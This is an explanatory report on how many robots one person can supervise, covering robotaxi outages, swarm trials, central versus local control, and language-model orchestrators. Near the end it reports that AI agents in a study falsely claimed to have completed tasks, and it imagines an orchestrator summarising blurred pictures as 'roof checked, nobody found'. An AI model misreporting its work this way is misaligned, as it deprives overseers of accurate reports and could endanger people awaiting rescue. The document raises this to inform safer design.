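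Now suppose a power cut knocks out the traffic signals, and each vehicle can drive for only 3 minutes before it needs help. Each operator can still clear 2 requests a minute, so the 8 of them can clear 16. Vehicles stop and join the queue until the ones still moving produce no more than 16 requests a minute. Each moving vehicle makes one request every 3 minutes, so 48 can keep moving. The operators are helping another 8, and the remaining 244 are waiting. With 16 leaving the queue each minute, the mean wait is about 15 minutes.

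The fan-out formula gives the same capacity. During the power cut, each operator can supervise 3/0.5 + 1 = 7 vehicles, so the team of eight can supervise 56, with 48 moving and 8 receiving help. On an ordinary day, each operator can supervise 61 vehicles and the team 488, so the company would have had good reason to think it had plenty of staff.

The queue also forms faster than it clears. About half the fleet would be waiting within three minutes of the power cut. If the signals came back on after the queue had reached its full length, the operators would need about 25 minutes to clear it.

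Average load is a poor measure of this risk. One such hour in a month would raise the average share of time operators are busy that month by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The company needs to know how many vehicles could need help at once for the same reason, and it can't learn that from its records of ordinary days.

Better software can make the problem worse if the company uses it to cut staff. Suppose an update doubles the time between requests to an hour, and the company cuts its operators from 8 to 4. They are still about 62% busy on an ordinary day. But if the update doesn't help with dark signals, the vehicles will still need help every 3 minutes in a power cut.

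| | Ordinary day, 8 operators | Power cut, 8 operators | Power cut, 4 operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests cleared per minute | 9.8 | 16 | 8 |
| Vehicles moving | 295 | 48 | 24 |
| Vehicles receiving help | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Vehicles waiting | Usually none | 244 | 272 |
| Mean wait | About 1.5 seconds | About 15 minutes | 34 minutes |

This model leaves out some things that would help, such as vehicles resolving their own problems while they wait. It also leaves out stopped vehicles blocking others, which then need help too.

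### San Francisco, December 2025

San Francisco's blackout on 20 December 2025 was a shared event of this kind. Fortune reported that a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses. As requests for confirmation from Waymo's robotaxis piled up, some cars stopped before intersections and others stopped in the middle of them, where drivers had to swerve around them. One resident described five robotaxis crowding the intersection outside his apartment. Waymo paused the service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

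A shortage of people may not explain the backlog. Two months later, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide. If it had as many in December, and each request took 30 seconds, they could have cleared 7,000 requests in 50 minutes, about one for every dark signal the cars crossed. But the requests may have taken longer, only some of the assistants may have been trained to answer them, or most of the requests may have arrived within a short period. Waymo has published none of these figures.

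Smith suspected that the queue was poorly managed, but offered two other possible explanations. The outage might have taken down the wireless networks, so that no help could reach the cars, or the cars might have been rejecting everything the assistants suggested. Waymo later said that responses were delayed, which fits a backlog better than a complete loss of communications but doesn't rule out that some cars rejected the advice they received.

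Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure", because the company couldn't deal with so many cars needing help at once, and said it should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble started. The worked example also supports suspending early. Its 8 operators could keep at most 56 vehicles running during the power cut. Sending the other 244 to park while they could still reach a suitable place would be much better than letting them stop at intersections.

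Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the fan-out study and now directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, wanted the US government to regulate remote operations and require a backup for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman said companies should need additional permits once their fleets grow beyond a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Koopman's main worry was an earthquake, which could stop thousands of robotaxis just when emergency vehicles needed the roads. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had already called for emergency plans that allow for lost communications and overwhelmed remote assistants.

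Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power outages, so that they could cross dark signals more decisively. It also said it would improve its emergency procedures and update its training for first responders. The software change means that cars need less confirmation and so make fewer requests, but only during power cuts. It would have been little use in the gridlock of 4 July 2026, which involved crowds, a closed bridge and poor phone service.

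### How many vehicles per assistant?

Published staffing figures are scarce. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) reported about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. According to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*, Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule. The Chinese figure is second-hand, and those operators may do a different job from Waymo's assistants.

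Waymo's 43 isn't a fan-out as the formula defines it. Not every vehicle is on the road at once, and some of the 70 belong to a specialist team that handles collisions and deals with the emergency services. The others work from a pool, answering requests as they come in, usually within seconds, rather than watching over particular vehicles.

An outsider would need to know how often the vehicles request help to judge whether 43 is comfortable. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo and the truck developer Aurora (2026), for that information. All seven refused to provide it, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office. Several called it commercially confidential. The report is critical of the industry throughout, but the companies' published letters support this finding.

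Waymo says in its letter that the vehicles resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an assistant answers, and that requests per mile have fallen as the software has improved. It expects this to continue and says that its staffing levels "will change accordingly". If that means fewer assistants per vehicle, the fleet could end up in the last column of the table, with the same load as before on an ordinary day and a longer queue in an emergency. That depends on how much spare capacity Waymo keeps, which the company doesn't disclose there.

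Zoox's letter describes a more direct safeguard. The company, owned by Amazon, monitors how busy its assistants are in real time. If necessary, it brings in more of them, transfers work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. The last measure limits the fleet to what the people on duty can support. It works only if the company acts almost immediately, since in the worked example about half the fleet is waiting within three minutes.

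### One commander and 100 robots

Robotaxi assistants answer separate questions from separate cars, whereas a field exercise in November 2021 tested whether one person could direct about 100 machines on a single mission. The exercise was the last in OFFSET, a DARPA programme on urban swarms, and took place at a military training site built to resemble a town. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concluded emphatically that one person can.

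The swarm mixed small drones and ground vehicles of several models. The commander couldn't see them directly and worked in a virtual-reality model of the town. Much of the mission followed a plan the team had written in advance, divided into phases that the commander triggered when conditions looked right. The commander could also order a tactic, such as surveying a building, and let the software choose suitable vehicles nearby. When a drone's battery ran low, another could replace it automatically.

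Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload from speech, background noise, and wearable-sensor signals such as heart-rate variability and posture. Every five seconds, neural networks used these measurements to estimate cognitive, auditory, speech and physical load. The researchers combined these four estimates with a figure for visual load and classed a combined score of 60 or more as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2% reached that threshold, or a little over half an hour in about 17 hours. Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the longest unbroken spell of overload in one mission segment lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds.

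The result shows that one person using group tactics and a prepared plan can supervise far more than the 10 machines in the flood search. It is less clear how far this applies to other operators, because there were only two commanders, and both had helped develop the system and used it every week. The figure for visual load came from a model built for another task, which is a significant weakness in a study of people wearing headsets. Other people changed the drones' batteries and walked through the launch area to reactivate drones that the simulated enemy had disabled. The robots' targets were printed tags designed for cameras to read easily, whereas a flood operator may have to decide whether a dark shape on a roof is a person.

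Workload is also only indirect evidence of safety. A commander who hasn't noticed a failing drone may have a normal workload. And a short overload can matter a great deal at the wrong time, since a drone flying at 10 metres per second covers more than 2 kilometres in 3 minutes 35 seconds.

More recent experiments have used smaller teams. The Norwegian course that Stensrud and colleagues described gave each operator up to three drones. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues at NASA asked ten certified drone pilots to supervise four simulated drones mapping a wildfire. In half the trials, an automated assistant displayed a risk score and recommended actions. It made no significant difference to the pilots' performance, workload, awareness or trust, although they seemed to prefer having it. The pilots' workload was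 low throughout, which left little for the assistant to reduce, and a study of ten people could easily miss a modest benefit.

Designers can also help an operator by removing the need to intervene. In *Towards safe collaboration between autonomous pilots and human crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues (2024) paired a crew member who wasn't a pilot with an automated pilot in a flight simulator. They had to gather intelligence at sea without flying over enemy ships that could damage the aircraft. One version of the automated pilot followed its waypoints and relied on the crew member to step in. The other steered around the ships by itself, which led to less damage and more predictable performance but longer missions. In the terms of the formula, the avoidance software lengthened neglect time.

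### Attention, trust and late takeover

The fan-out formula treats an operator as either busy or available, but an available operator may not be paying attention. Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare, tends to fade when little happens on a screen for a long time. Cummings and Mitchell note that operators can lose awareness through boredom and complacency as well as overwork. Giving an operator fewer machines therefore won't necessarily make them more alert.

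Neogi and colleagues point out that the Fitts report, usually cited as evidence that people are bad at monitoring, found them to be poor *passive* monitors, not poor monitors in general. This matters for design because an operator who regularly has to check a drone's position or choose its next area has a reason to keep looking. Neogi and colleagues also give a reason to keep people involved. In a set of major incidents that pilots had stopped from becoming catastrophes, 55% involved an equipment malfunction, and over 45% of those cases had no defined checklist or procedure for the malfunction.

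Over-trust is a separate problem, because even an alert operator may accept the software's recommendations without checking them. Participants in Agbeyibor and colleagues' simulator adjusted their trust when the automated pilot failed, as designers would want. But they had to see failures to make that adjustment, and operators of a reliable system see few.

Both problems can lead to late takeover, when a person intervenes correctly but too late. In January 2026 the US Coast Guard issued findings on an autonomous vessel that had struck a rowing scull, a narrow boat that sits low in the water and whose rower faces backwards. Suppose, using invented figures, that an autonomous vessel is travelling at 8 metres per second and its camera can first make out a scull 120 metres ahead. The supervisor has 15 seconds to prevent a collision. If noticing the scull takes 5 seconds, understanding that the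 vessel isn't going to turn takes another 5, and sending a command takes 3, the vessel has 2 seconds left to change course. If the supervisor spends the first 10 seconds looking at a different vessel, the command comes 8 seconds after the collision.

An assurance case that lists "the operator will take over" as a safeguard needs evidence of how long takeover takes when the operator is supervising the full number of machines and several uneventful hours have passed. Trials with an alert operator who knows something is about to go wrong will give times that are too short.

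Waymo's arrangement avoids part of the problem, since its assistants don't have to stay vigilant over quiet vehicles and the car handles braking and collision avoidance itself. But each assistant joins a situation without having followed it, and has to work out what is going on. Cummings and Mitchell expected this reorientation to add to waiting times, but couldn't separate it from the rest of the interaction in their data.

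Even a brief exchange can lead to mistakes. The companies assured Senator Markey that their vehicles would reject unsafe advice. However, his office's report cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The assistant and the car were each meant to guard against the other's errors, but neither caught this one.

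### Do group commands remove the limit?

Some researchers would say counting machines per person is the wrong approach. Adams compares the swarm commander to a quarterback, who chooses a play and adjusts it slightly without directing every player. If one command can direct ten drones, an operator with a fan-out of 11 can manage 11 groups, or 110 drones. Between commands, the machines can operate on their own and report only exceptions.

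The OFFSET exercise shows that this works for giving orders. But exceptions often concern one machine at a time, and their number grows with the size of the team. Suppose each of 100 drones has a problem every 50 minutes, and each problem takes 30 seconds to resolve. One operator would then face two problems a minute and have no time left to command the groups. If each drone had a problem only every 200 minutes, resolving them would take 25% of the operator's time. Group commands and more reliable machines can therefore greatly increase the number of machines one person can supervise, but the rate of exceptions still limits that number.

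Supervision by exception also depends on machines detecting when they need help. The 12 flood drones that descend together when the air pressure falls would report nothing, because their own measurements would show the correct height. The operator would have to notice the problem by watching them, which is the task that supervision by exception is meant to remove.

Shared events are harder to judge because a single command can resolve some of them. In half of the NASA trials, a change in the weather reduced visibility for all four drones. The pilots could land them all with one command, and they didn't find these trials measurably harder than the ones in which a single drone had a battery problem. Dark traffic signals are more difficult because the right action depends on what is happening at each intersection. With its software update, Waymo is trying to replace thousands of separate confirmations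 with one decision for the whole fleet. That would prevent the queue, but if the decision is wrong for some intersections, such as those where police are directing traffic, every car that reaches one could make the same mistake.

The flood search team should plan around how many machines could need separate decisions at once. If the river surges and 10 machines each need a minute of the same operator's attention, the last one waits 9 minutes, perhaps in rising water. The team could send out fewer machines, or give them all a common fallback that is safe in a surge. It could also shift authority for some of those decisions from the operator to the machines.

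## Should decisions be made at the edge or at the centre?

A machine that decides for itself doesn't have to wait for a busy operator or a working radio link. But it also acts without help from anyone who can see beyond its own sensors. Engineers often present this as a choice between central and local control. In practice, a team can place each of four things separately:

- information, such as the map, the camera images and the machines' positions;
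- planning, or working out which machine should do what;
- authority, or the right to commit a machine to an action;
- fallback, or what a machine does when it loses something it needs.

Warehouses already combine central and local decisions. *Position* (2026), a paper on machines that learn to cooperate, describes a central planner that assigns tasks and routes while each robot makes its own navigation and safety decisions. This arrangement now covers more than one million robots. A flooded town is less orderly than a warehouse and has worse radio links, so the right mix there may be different.

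### What each arrangement costs

Pooling information takes bandwidth. If each of the 24 drones in the flood search sends video at 4 megabits per second, the centre needs a link that can carry 96 megabits per second. If each drone instead processes its own images and sends a 100-byte report every second, the whole fleet needs about 19 kilobits per second, or 5,000 times less. But then nobody at the centre can spot a person that a drone's software has missed.

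Keeping information local leads to wasted work. *Communication-Constrained Multi-Robot Exploration With Adaptive Communication Windows* (2026) describes how a robot out of contact may explore ground that a teammate has already covered. *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026) offers a way to measure the loss by comparing two arrangements. In one, the robots pool what they know by exchanging messages. In the other, a single AI model receives every robot's camera image and private information and chooses all their actions. With two of the models it tested, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, central control gave a meaningful advantage only on the hard version of the tasks. On the easy version, the robots scored 0.92 on both measures of success without central control.

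Even a centre that receives all of its team's data may have little information. *FireGround* (2026), a test of robots responding to house fires, also compares central with separate control. When the robots rely on their own sensors, its central controller can combine only what they have found. Likewise, the flood centre can't see a street that no drone has visited, although it may have river gauge readings that the drones lack.

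Central planning makes it easier to keep decisions consistent. Suppose two identical drones detect people on two roofs. If both apply the same rule to the same data, both fly to the same roof. If each picks at random, they still choose the same roof half the time. One message from the centre could send them to different roofs. *Position* argues more generally that interchangeable machines acting separately can't select among several equally good joint plans. Numbering the drones would also work here, provided they both have the same list.

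Robots can also negotiate, for example by bidding for tasks. *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), a survey, notes that this removes the dependence on a single planner, but the robots still have to reach compatible decisions. Negotiation takes time, and it needs radio messages, so jamming can stop it just as it can cut robots off from a centre. The survey uses "decentralized" both for robots that exchange messages and for robots that only watch their neighbours, but only the second kind could carry on as before if every radio channel failed.

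Central authority delays decisions. If approval takes 3 seconds to arrive, a drone flying at 10 metres per second covers 30 metres while it waits, so it can't ask permission to avoid a power cable. But a ground vehicle on dry land can usually wait a minute for permission to enter moving water.

Fallback has to work locally, because losing the link can trigger it. People at the centre can still choose the fallback beforehand, but choosing the same one for every machine may create a common-cause failure. Suppose all 24 drones return to one car park when the link drops and land one at a time, taking 30 seconds each. The last drone must hover for 11.5 minutes, possibly on a nearly empty battery.

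### When is a centre worth waiting for?

Suppose a central decision is wrong 0.1% of the time and a local decision is wrong 1% of the time. Under central control, a machine that can't reach the centre waits, and waiting does harm 5% of the time. If the link is up for a fraction *p* of the time, the average error under central control is:

0.001*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)

This is lower than the local error of 0.01 when *p* exceeds 0.04/0.049, or about 0.82. Central control therefore makes fewer errors on average only if the link is up more than about 82% of the time, even though its decisions are ten times as reliable.

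The result depends heavily on how dangerous it is to wait:

| How often waiting does harm | How much of the time the link must be up |
|---|---|
| 1% | Any of the time |
| 2% | 53% |
| 5% | 82% |
| 20% | 95% |

A ground vehicle parked on a hill belongs near the top of this table and a drone with a low battery near the bottom, so the same team could sensibly use central control for the vehicle and local control for the drone. Better on-board software also weakens the argument for waiting. If the local error falls to 0.5%, the break-even point in the 5% case rises to 92%.

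A machine could also let the centre decide when the link is up and decide locally when it is down. With the link up 90% of the time, the average error is 0.59% under central control, 1% under local control and 0.19% with the combination. The combination has a lower average error than either method alone whenever the link is up some of the time but not always. This assumes that the machine detects a lost link immediately and that the handover never goes wrong.

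The team can sometimes improve the link, but doing so can take time away from its task. A flood drone that hovers as a radio relay, for example, isn't searching. The robots in *Communication-Constrained Multi-Robot Exploration With Adaptive Communication Windows* estimate how much effort it would take to get back in touch with teammates, and try only if it is low. According to *CoCoPlan* (2026), constant contact makes a team less efficient at its task, while occasional contact between pairs spreads information slowly.

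Averages also don't show how many machines go wrong together. Suppose a central error gives all 30 machines in the flood search the same bad decision, while local errors are independent. Central control produces an average of 0.03 bad decisions per round, and local control produces 0.3. But about once in every 1,000 rounds, central control gets all 30 wrong. Under local control, the chance that even ten machines go wrong in the same round is about 1 in 4 trillion. Thirty bad decisions at once may end a search that could usually tolerate one every few rounds.

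That comparison is too kind to local control for the 12 drones from one maker, which share software and so don't make independent errors.

### Two dozen boats and one satellite network

In August 2025, a worldwide outage of the Starlink satellite network interrupted a US Navy test and left two dozen uncrewed boats floating off the California coast. *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Marine Link and based partly on internal Navy documents, reports that operations stopped for almost an hour.

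Starlink advertises average uptime of more than 99.9%, according to Futurism's *Hefty Payload*. That is far above any break-even point in the table, but it still allows almost nine hours of outage a year, and a single outage could affect every boat at once. Drifting for an hour may be acceptable in a test area, but it could be disastrous in a shipping lane or under attack.

The Navy had a different problem in April 2025, during tests with several boats and flying drones. Starlink's connection was unreliable because controlling many systems used so much data. In its safety report, the Navy also blamed radios and a network system from other suppliers. In this case, the size of the team made the link worse, so an uptime figure measured with one boat could be badly wrong for 24.

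Bryan Clark, an expert on autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, told Reuters that the benefits of such a widely available service justify accepting its vulnerabilities. The break-even calculation supports that view as long as the boats have an acceptable way to wait.

### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, China. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic police officer who said the outage had affected at least 100 cars. Apollo Go had more than 1,000 robotaxis in the city.

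Some of the cars had stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads, with traffic passing on both sides. The doors opened, but passengers hesitated to get out, and local media reported that some spent nearly two hours inside. Police said nobody was injured, although videos showed other vehicles hitting stationary robotaxis.

Some passengers got help much faster than others. Lu Guanggu told Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, that the car stopped on an elevated ring road and customer service didn't answer. After about 30 minutes, Lu received an automated message citing a "network issue", and the car left the main carriageway only after the SOS system responded. *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes another passenger who pressed the emergency button repeatedly, but the system ended the call each time. That passenger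 got through only after more than 20 phone calls. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes a third passenger who reached an agent within seconds and got out.

Police preliminarily attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" and said the investigation was continuing. On 2 April, a city transport official promised that the authorities would publish their conclusions. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that regulators stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles nationwide and told local governments to review their own operations.

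The review ended in late June and permits gradually resumed. But according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), neither the government nor Baidu had publicly explained the cause by 24 July. The cars returned to some outer districts of Wuhan in August. In early September, FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed. But Baidu's new terms of service listed network faults and communication failures among the risks that passengers accept.

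The most common explanation is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's central computers. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that this was more likely than a failure of the driving software. 凤凰网's commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states as fact, without giving a source, that the lost connection triggered a "minimal-risk" fallback that stopped each car where it was.

Lu's experience fits this explanation, since the car could evidently still drive. But one passenger's account can't rule out a bad command or faulty data from the centre, either of which could also stop many cars at once. Baidu needs a better fallback if lost contact caused the stoppage, or a way for the cars to reject bad commands if the centre sent one. A full explanation would also have to cover whether other Apollo Go cars on the road kept going, and why.

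### Can a team do without a centre?

The robotaxi failure in Wuhan strengthens the case for decentralising decisions. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) argues that central management exposes a fleet to a kind of common-cause failure with no equivalent in conventional transport. That is an exaggeration, since a signalling fault can stop trains across a region. However, railways keep other traffic off the track, while a stopped robotaxi has other drivers approaching from behind.

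If each car could reach a safe stopping place without outside help, the loss of the centre or an attack on it would only be an inconvenience. In a centralised fleet, such an attack could give the attacker control of every machine.

The case for keeping a centre is that reasonable local decisions can add up to a bad result. If six ground vehicles each choose the quickest dry road out of the flooded town, they may all choose the same bridge, which ambulances also need. A centre can send three of the vehicles another way. It can also compare the needs of two districts when neither has a reason to give up its drones, and withdraw a whole fleet when engineers discover a dangerous flaw.

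These arguments mostly concern different things. A single point of failure is most dangerous when authority and fallback depend on it, while an overall view helps mainly with information and planning. A team can therefore follow a central plan and still carry on safely if updates from the centre stop. The arguments conflict mainly over decisions that are both urgent and shared, such as which of two vehicles should leave a flooding street first. Both vehicles could be trapped if they wait for the centre or if they make local decisions that clash.

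### Designs in between

The simplest compromise is to delegate authority in advance, within limits. The flood centre might let a drone search one area below 60 metres, choosing its own route, until 15:00. If the centre loses contact and gives the same area to another drone at 14:40, both drones will have authority to be there. The centre should instead wait until the first drone's authority has expired, plus a margin for differences between their clocks. Engineers need evidence that the drone stays within its limits, and that those limits remain safe until 15:00 even if conditions change and nobody can tell the drone.

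Another design leaves control with the machine but lets the centre override it. This helps when the centre has information that the machine lacks, such as a report of a surge upstream. But an override can arrive too late. If an order takes 20 seconds to arrive, a ground vehicle moving at 2 metres per second travels 40 metres in that time, so an order to stop sent while the vehicle is on dry land may reach it in the middle of a ford. Orders therefore need a time stamp and an expiry time, and the vehicle needs a rule for rejecting orders that would make matters worse.

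The override also has to resist attack. In research described in *Assured Autonomy*, Bagchi and colleagues considered attackers at the server, at intermediate points in the network and at the sensors, and the possibility that these attackers work together. An assurance case that covers only the centre's computers would leave out the intermediate points and the sensors.

Lost-link rules determine what a machine does when messages stop. *Position* gives two options for a robot that misses an update: keep following the last valid signal or switch to its own local policy. Keeping the last signal is usually harmless if it was "search the northern district", but not if it was "the crossing is clear". A drone that declares the link lost after 2 seconds will abandon its task at every brief interruption, while one that waits 2 minutes may fly more than a kilometre on old instructions.

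A link can also fail in only one direction. If a drone's receiver fails but its transmitter still works, the centre keeps getting position reports and may assume that its orders are arriving. The drone should therefore acknowledge each order, and the centre should treat a missing acknowledgement as a lost link. Engineers have to show that the fallback is safe wherever it might start, including when every machine starts it at once. Whatever caused 100 Apollo Go cars to stop in traffic, the result suggests that the design did not meet that test.

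China's new rules address part of this. According to the 凤凰网 commentary, the draft of a national standard required a car to complete a reasonable manoeuvre using its on-board system when communication is unstable or remote help fails. TechNode reports that the final version covers remote assistance and takes effect on 1 July 2027. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide compiled with the help of language models, reports that new measures in Shanghai require companies to dispatch staff within 15 minutes to a driverless test vehicle that can't move. A company can manage this for one car, but if 100 stop together, it needs enough staff to reach all of them.

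A team that loses its centre could instead elect a leader from its members. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, published by the Australian Army's research centre, mentions a related proposal by Walker and colleagues, in which people guide a swarm through selected leaders. If the network splits, though, each part could elect its own leader. In the flood search, requiring votes from at least 16 of the 30 machines would prevent this, because two separate groups can't both have a majority. But if the machines split 15 and 15, neither group can elect a leader.

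An old leader may also come back into range and resume giving orders. Engineers usually guard against this by numbering each period of leadership and having machines reject orders with an older number. They must also show that there is never more than one valid leader and that the team stays safe when there is none. Finally, they have to decide what the leader may order, since winning an election shouldn't give a drone authority that people never delegated.

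The most flexible design shifts authority as the link changes. *Facultative Swarming* (2026) argues that robots should be able to switch between central planning and swarming, because real environments alternate between conditions that suit each. It distinguishes this from adjustable autonomy, which changes how much a machine does alone but not how the group coordinates. The combination in the break-even example, with its error of 0.19%, is a simple case of shifting authority.

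The weakness of switching between central and local control is that a drone may switch too often. If it changes to local control whenever fewer than 80% of messages arrive, a link that hovers around 80% will make it switch back and forth, perhaps dropping a task each time. A better rule might switch to local control when fewer than 60% arrive, and return to central control only after the rate has stayed above 90% for two minutes.

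Reception will also differ from place to place, so some machines may follow the central plan while their neighbours decide locally. Thirty machines, each in either mode, can form about a billion (2³⁰) combinations. Testing the team with every machine in central mode, then with every machine in local mode, covers only two of them. Engineers need a rule that keeps the team safe in every combination, such as never letting a machine enter another's area until it has confirmation that the area is free.

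### Giving the team its goals

Machines that lose contact need information about their goals. The Australian Army framework addresses this problem for the Army's "hyper-teaming" project, in which people, swarms and other robots carry out surveillance on land and in the air. People decide the order of movements, the means of communication and the surveillance priorities. The robots may vary the order as conditions change, depending on their level of autonomy.

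The framework distinguishes two kinds of team. In a human-machine team, each member has its own role, and somebody has to coordinate who tells what to whom. In a resilient swarm, similar machines redistribute work and manage communication among themselves, so people can give them one collective goal. The 12 drones from one maker could form such a swarm, but all 24 together could not, because the framework limits a swarm to a single type of machine.

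Goals should be specific, measurable and time-limited, and should make clear whether they belong to one machine or to the group. "Search the north quickly" meets none of these criteria. "The 12 drones photograph every roof north of the railway by 15:00" is much better. The time limit matters because a delay could make information unusable in a safety-critical setting. In the framework's example, one member returns data after 10 minutes and another after 30.

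As the team grows, the framework asks planners to:

- identify which information is safety-critical and how to check it in the time available;
- settle who communicates with whom;
- map which members depend on one another and monitor the critical points.

For the flood search, that map might show that all 24 drones rely on one charging station. It also warns that human decisions may come too slowly for the machines' deadlines, and that even a few minutes spent checking information can disrupt an operation. A planner who requires the centre to confirm every sighting therefore has to allow time for those checks before the 15:00 deadline.

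The framework is a reasoned checklist applied to a planned use, and it comes with no trial showing that teams that follow it are safer. It requires that a goal be either achieved or not achieved, which suits a task with an end but works less well for a condition that must hold throughout, such as keeping a drone over any vehicle in moving water.

Clear goals can also conflict. A drone may be unable to both finish checking its roofs by 15:00 and keep watching a vehicle stalled in a ford. An operator can choose between the two goals while the link works. If nobody has ranked them before the link drops, the drone will follow whatever priority its maker built in, and the other maker's drones may follow the opposite one.

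## What changes when language models coordinate the team?

Under the Australian Army framework, goals should be specific, measurable and time-limited, but people under pressure seldom talk that way. An operator in the flood search is more likely to say, "Check the school roof, then send a vehicle by the north road if it's dry." Somebody still has to work out which school, drone and vehicle.

A language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text, can do much of this work. One model may act as an orchestrator, turning the operator's instructions into tasks for every machine, or several models may share the work, perhaps with one on board each machine. Researchers usually call a model an agent if it can use tools and work through a task in many steps.

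### The Orchestrator challenge

In January 2026 the Pentagon offered up to $100 million in prizes for orchestrator software. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) describes technology that translates a commander's intent, expressed by voice, text or touch, into actions by many kinds of vehicle. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, whose Defense Autonomous Warfare Group is running the challenge with the unit and the Navy, wanted commanders to give orders in plain language instead of clicking through menus. He also said that the human must always understand what the system is doing and why. The announcement doesn't mention language models by name, but they are well suited to interpreting free-form orders.

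Earlier military swarms had simpler jobs. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* describes one Navy programme in which about a dozen boats performed very simple manoeuvres and another that used choreographed manoeuvres. The new software has to coordinate machines that come from different makers and can make their own decisions.

Companies complete a series of increasingly difficult sprints and drop out if they fail one. The outcome is still unknown. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reported on 19 November that the department had "advanced" the programme and would publish the results when the challenge ends. The article doesn't say how often the software misunderstands an order.

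### What the operator gains

Suppose an operator takes 5 minutes to set up tasks for 10 machines using menus, at 30 seconds each. Telling a language model what the machines should do might take 20 seconds. If the operator then spends 10 seconds checking each task the model proposes, the total is 2 minutes. The model has shortened the interaction time in the fan-out formula.

Skipping the check would save another 100 seconds, which is tempting when several machines are waiting. The time saved therefore depends partly on how much the operator trusts the model. Operators who check nothing would score better in trials that measure only speed.

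An operator can also use plain language to give information that a menu has no field for. If the operator mentions that the people in the school need insulin, the model could look for another route when the north road turns out to be flooded, instead of just reporting that the task failed. It could also ask which school the operator means.

There is little evidence so far that orchestrators reduce workload in the field. A Navy SEAL quoted by Newsroom America said the new capabilities "cut operator workload", but the article gives no measurements. In the NASA trials with four simulated drones, an automated assistant did not significantly change pilots' workload, which was already low.

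### From a sentence to thirty machines

An order passes through interpretation, task breakdown, assignment, execution and reporting back. An error at any of these five steps can spread to machines that are working properly.

**Interpretation.** The town has two schools. The operator means the secondary school, but the model chooses the primary school. A drone flies there, takes clear pictures and finds nobody. The model reports that the school is empty, and the operator crosses the secondary school off the list. Checks on the drone wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the drone worked correctly.

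A human dispatcher might have hesitated and asked. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, points out that people signal the limits of their understanding in ways colleagues learn to recognize, while current AI systems sound almost equally fluent whether or not they have good grounds for what they say. The flood team could compensate by having the model highlight the building on a map before it sends anything.

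**Task breakdown.** The model splits the order into "photograph the roof" and "send a vehicle by the north road", but omits the condition that the road must be dry. The vehicle leaves at once and reaches a flooded dip that no drone has surveyed.

The model assigns the task to the nearest drone with enough battery, but that drone is watching another vehicle cross moving water. When the drone leaves, an order unrelated to that vehicle puts the people in it in danger.

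**Execution.** The model orders a vehicle to set off, but the link drops before the acknowledgement arrives. The model treats the order as failed and sends a second vehicle. The first vehicle had received the order, so the two meet on a single-lane road with water on both sides. The repeated request, which would often be harmless in software, blocks the road.

A language model that coordinates the team may report that a task is complete when it isn't. In a flood search, for example, rain might blur a drone's pictures of half a roof, and the model might summarise them as "roof checked, nobody found". The control centre would then move its drones to another district. Shwartz, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2026) saw false reports like this when twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts, file systems and the ability to run commands. In several cases,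 an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. The researchers could check such a report by inspecting the computer, but the flood team would have to send a drone back to the roof.

If each step is done correctly 98% of the time, and errors are independent, about 90% of orders get through all five steps without an error. With 60 orders a day, about six go wrong. Having the model repeat the order back would catch some errors of interpretation, and having it show the plan would catch some errors in breakdown and assignment. Neither would help with errors in execution or reporting, which happen after the operator has approved the plan.

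### How agent teams fail in experiments

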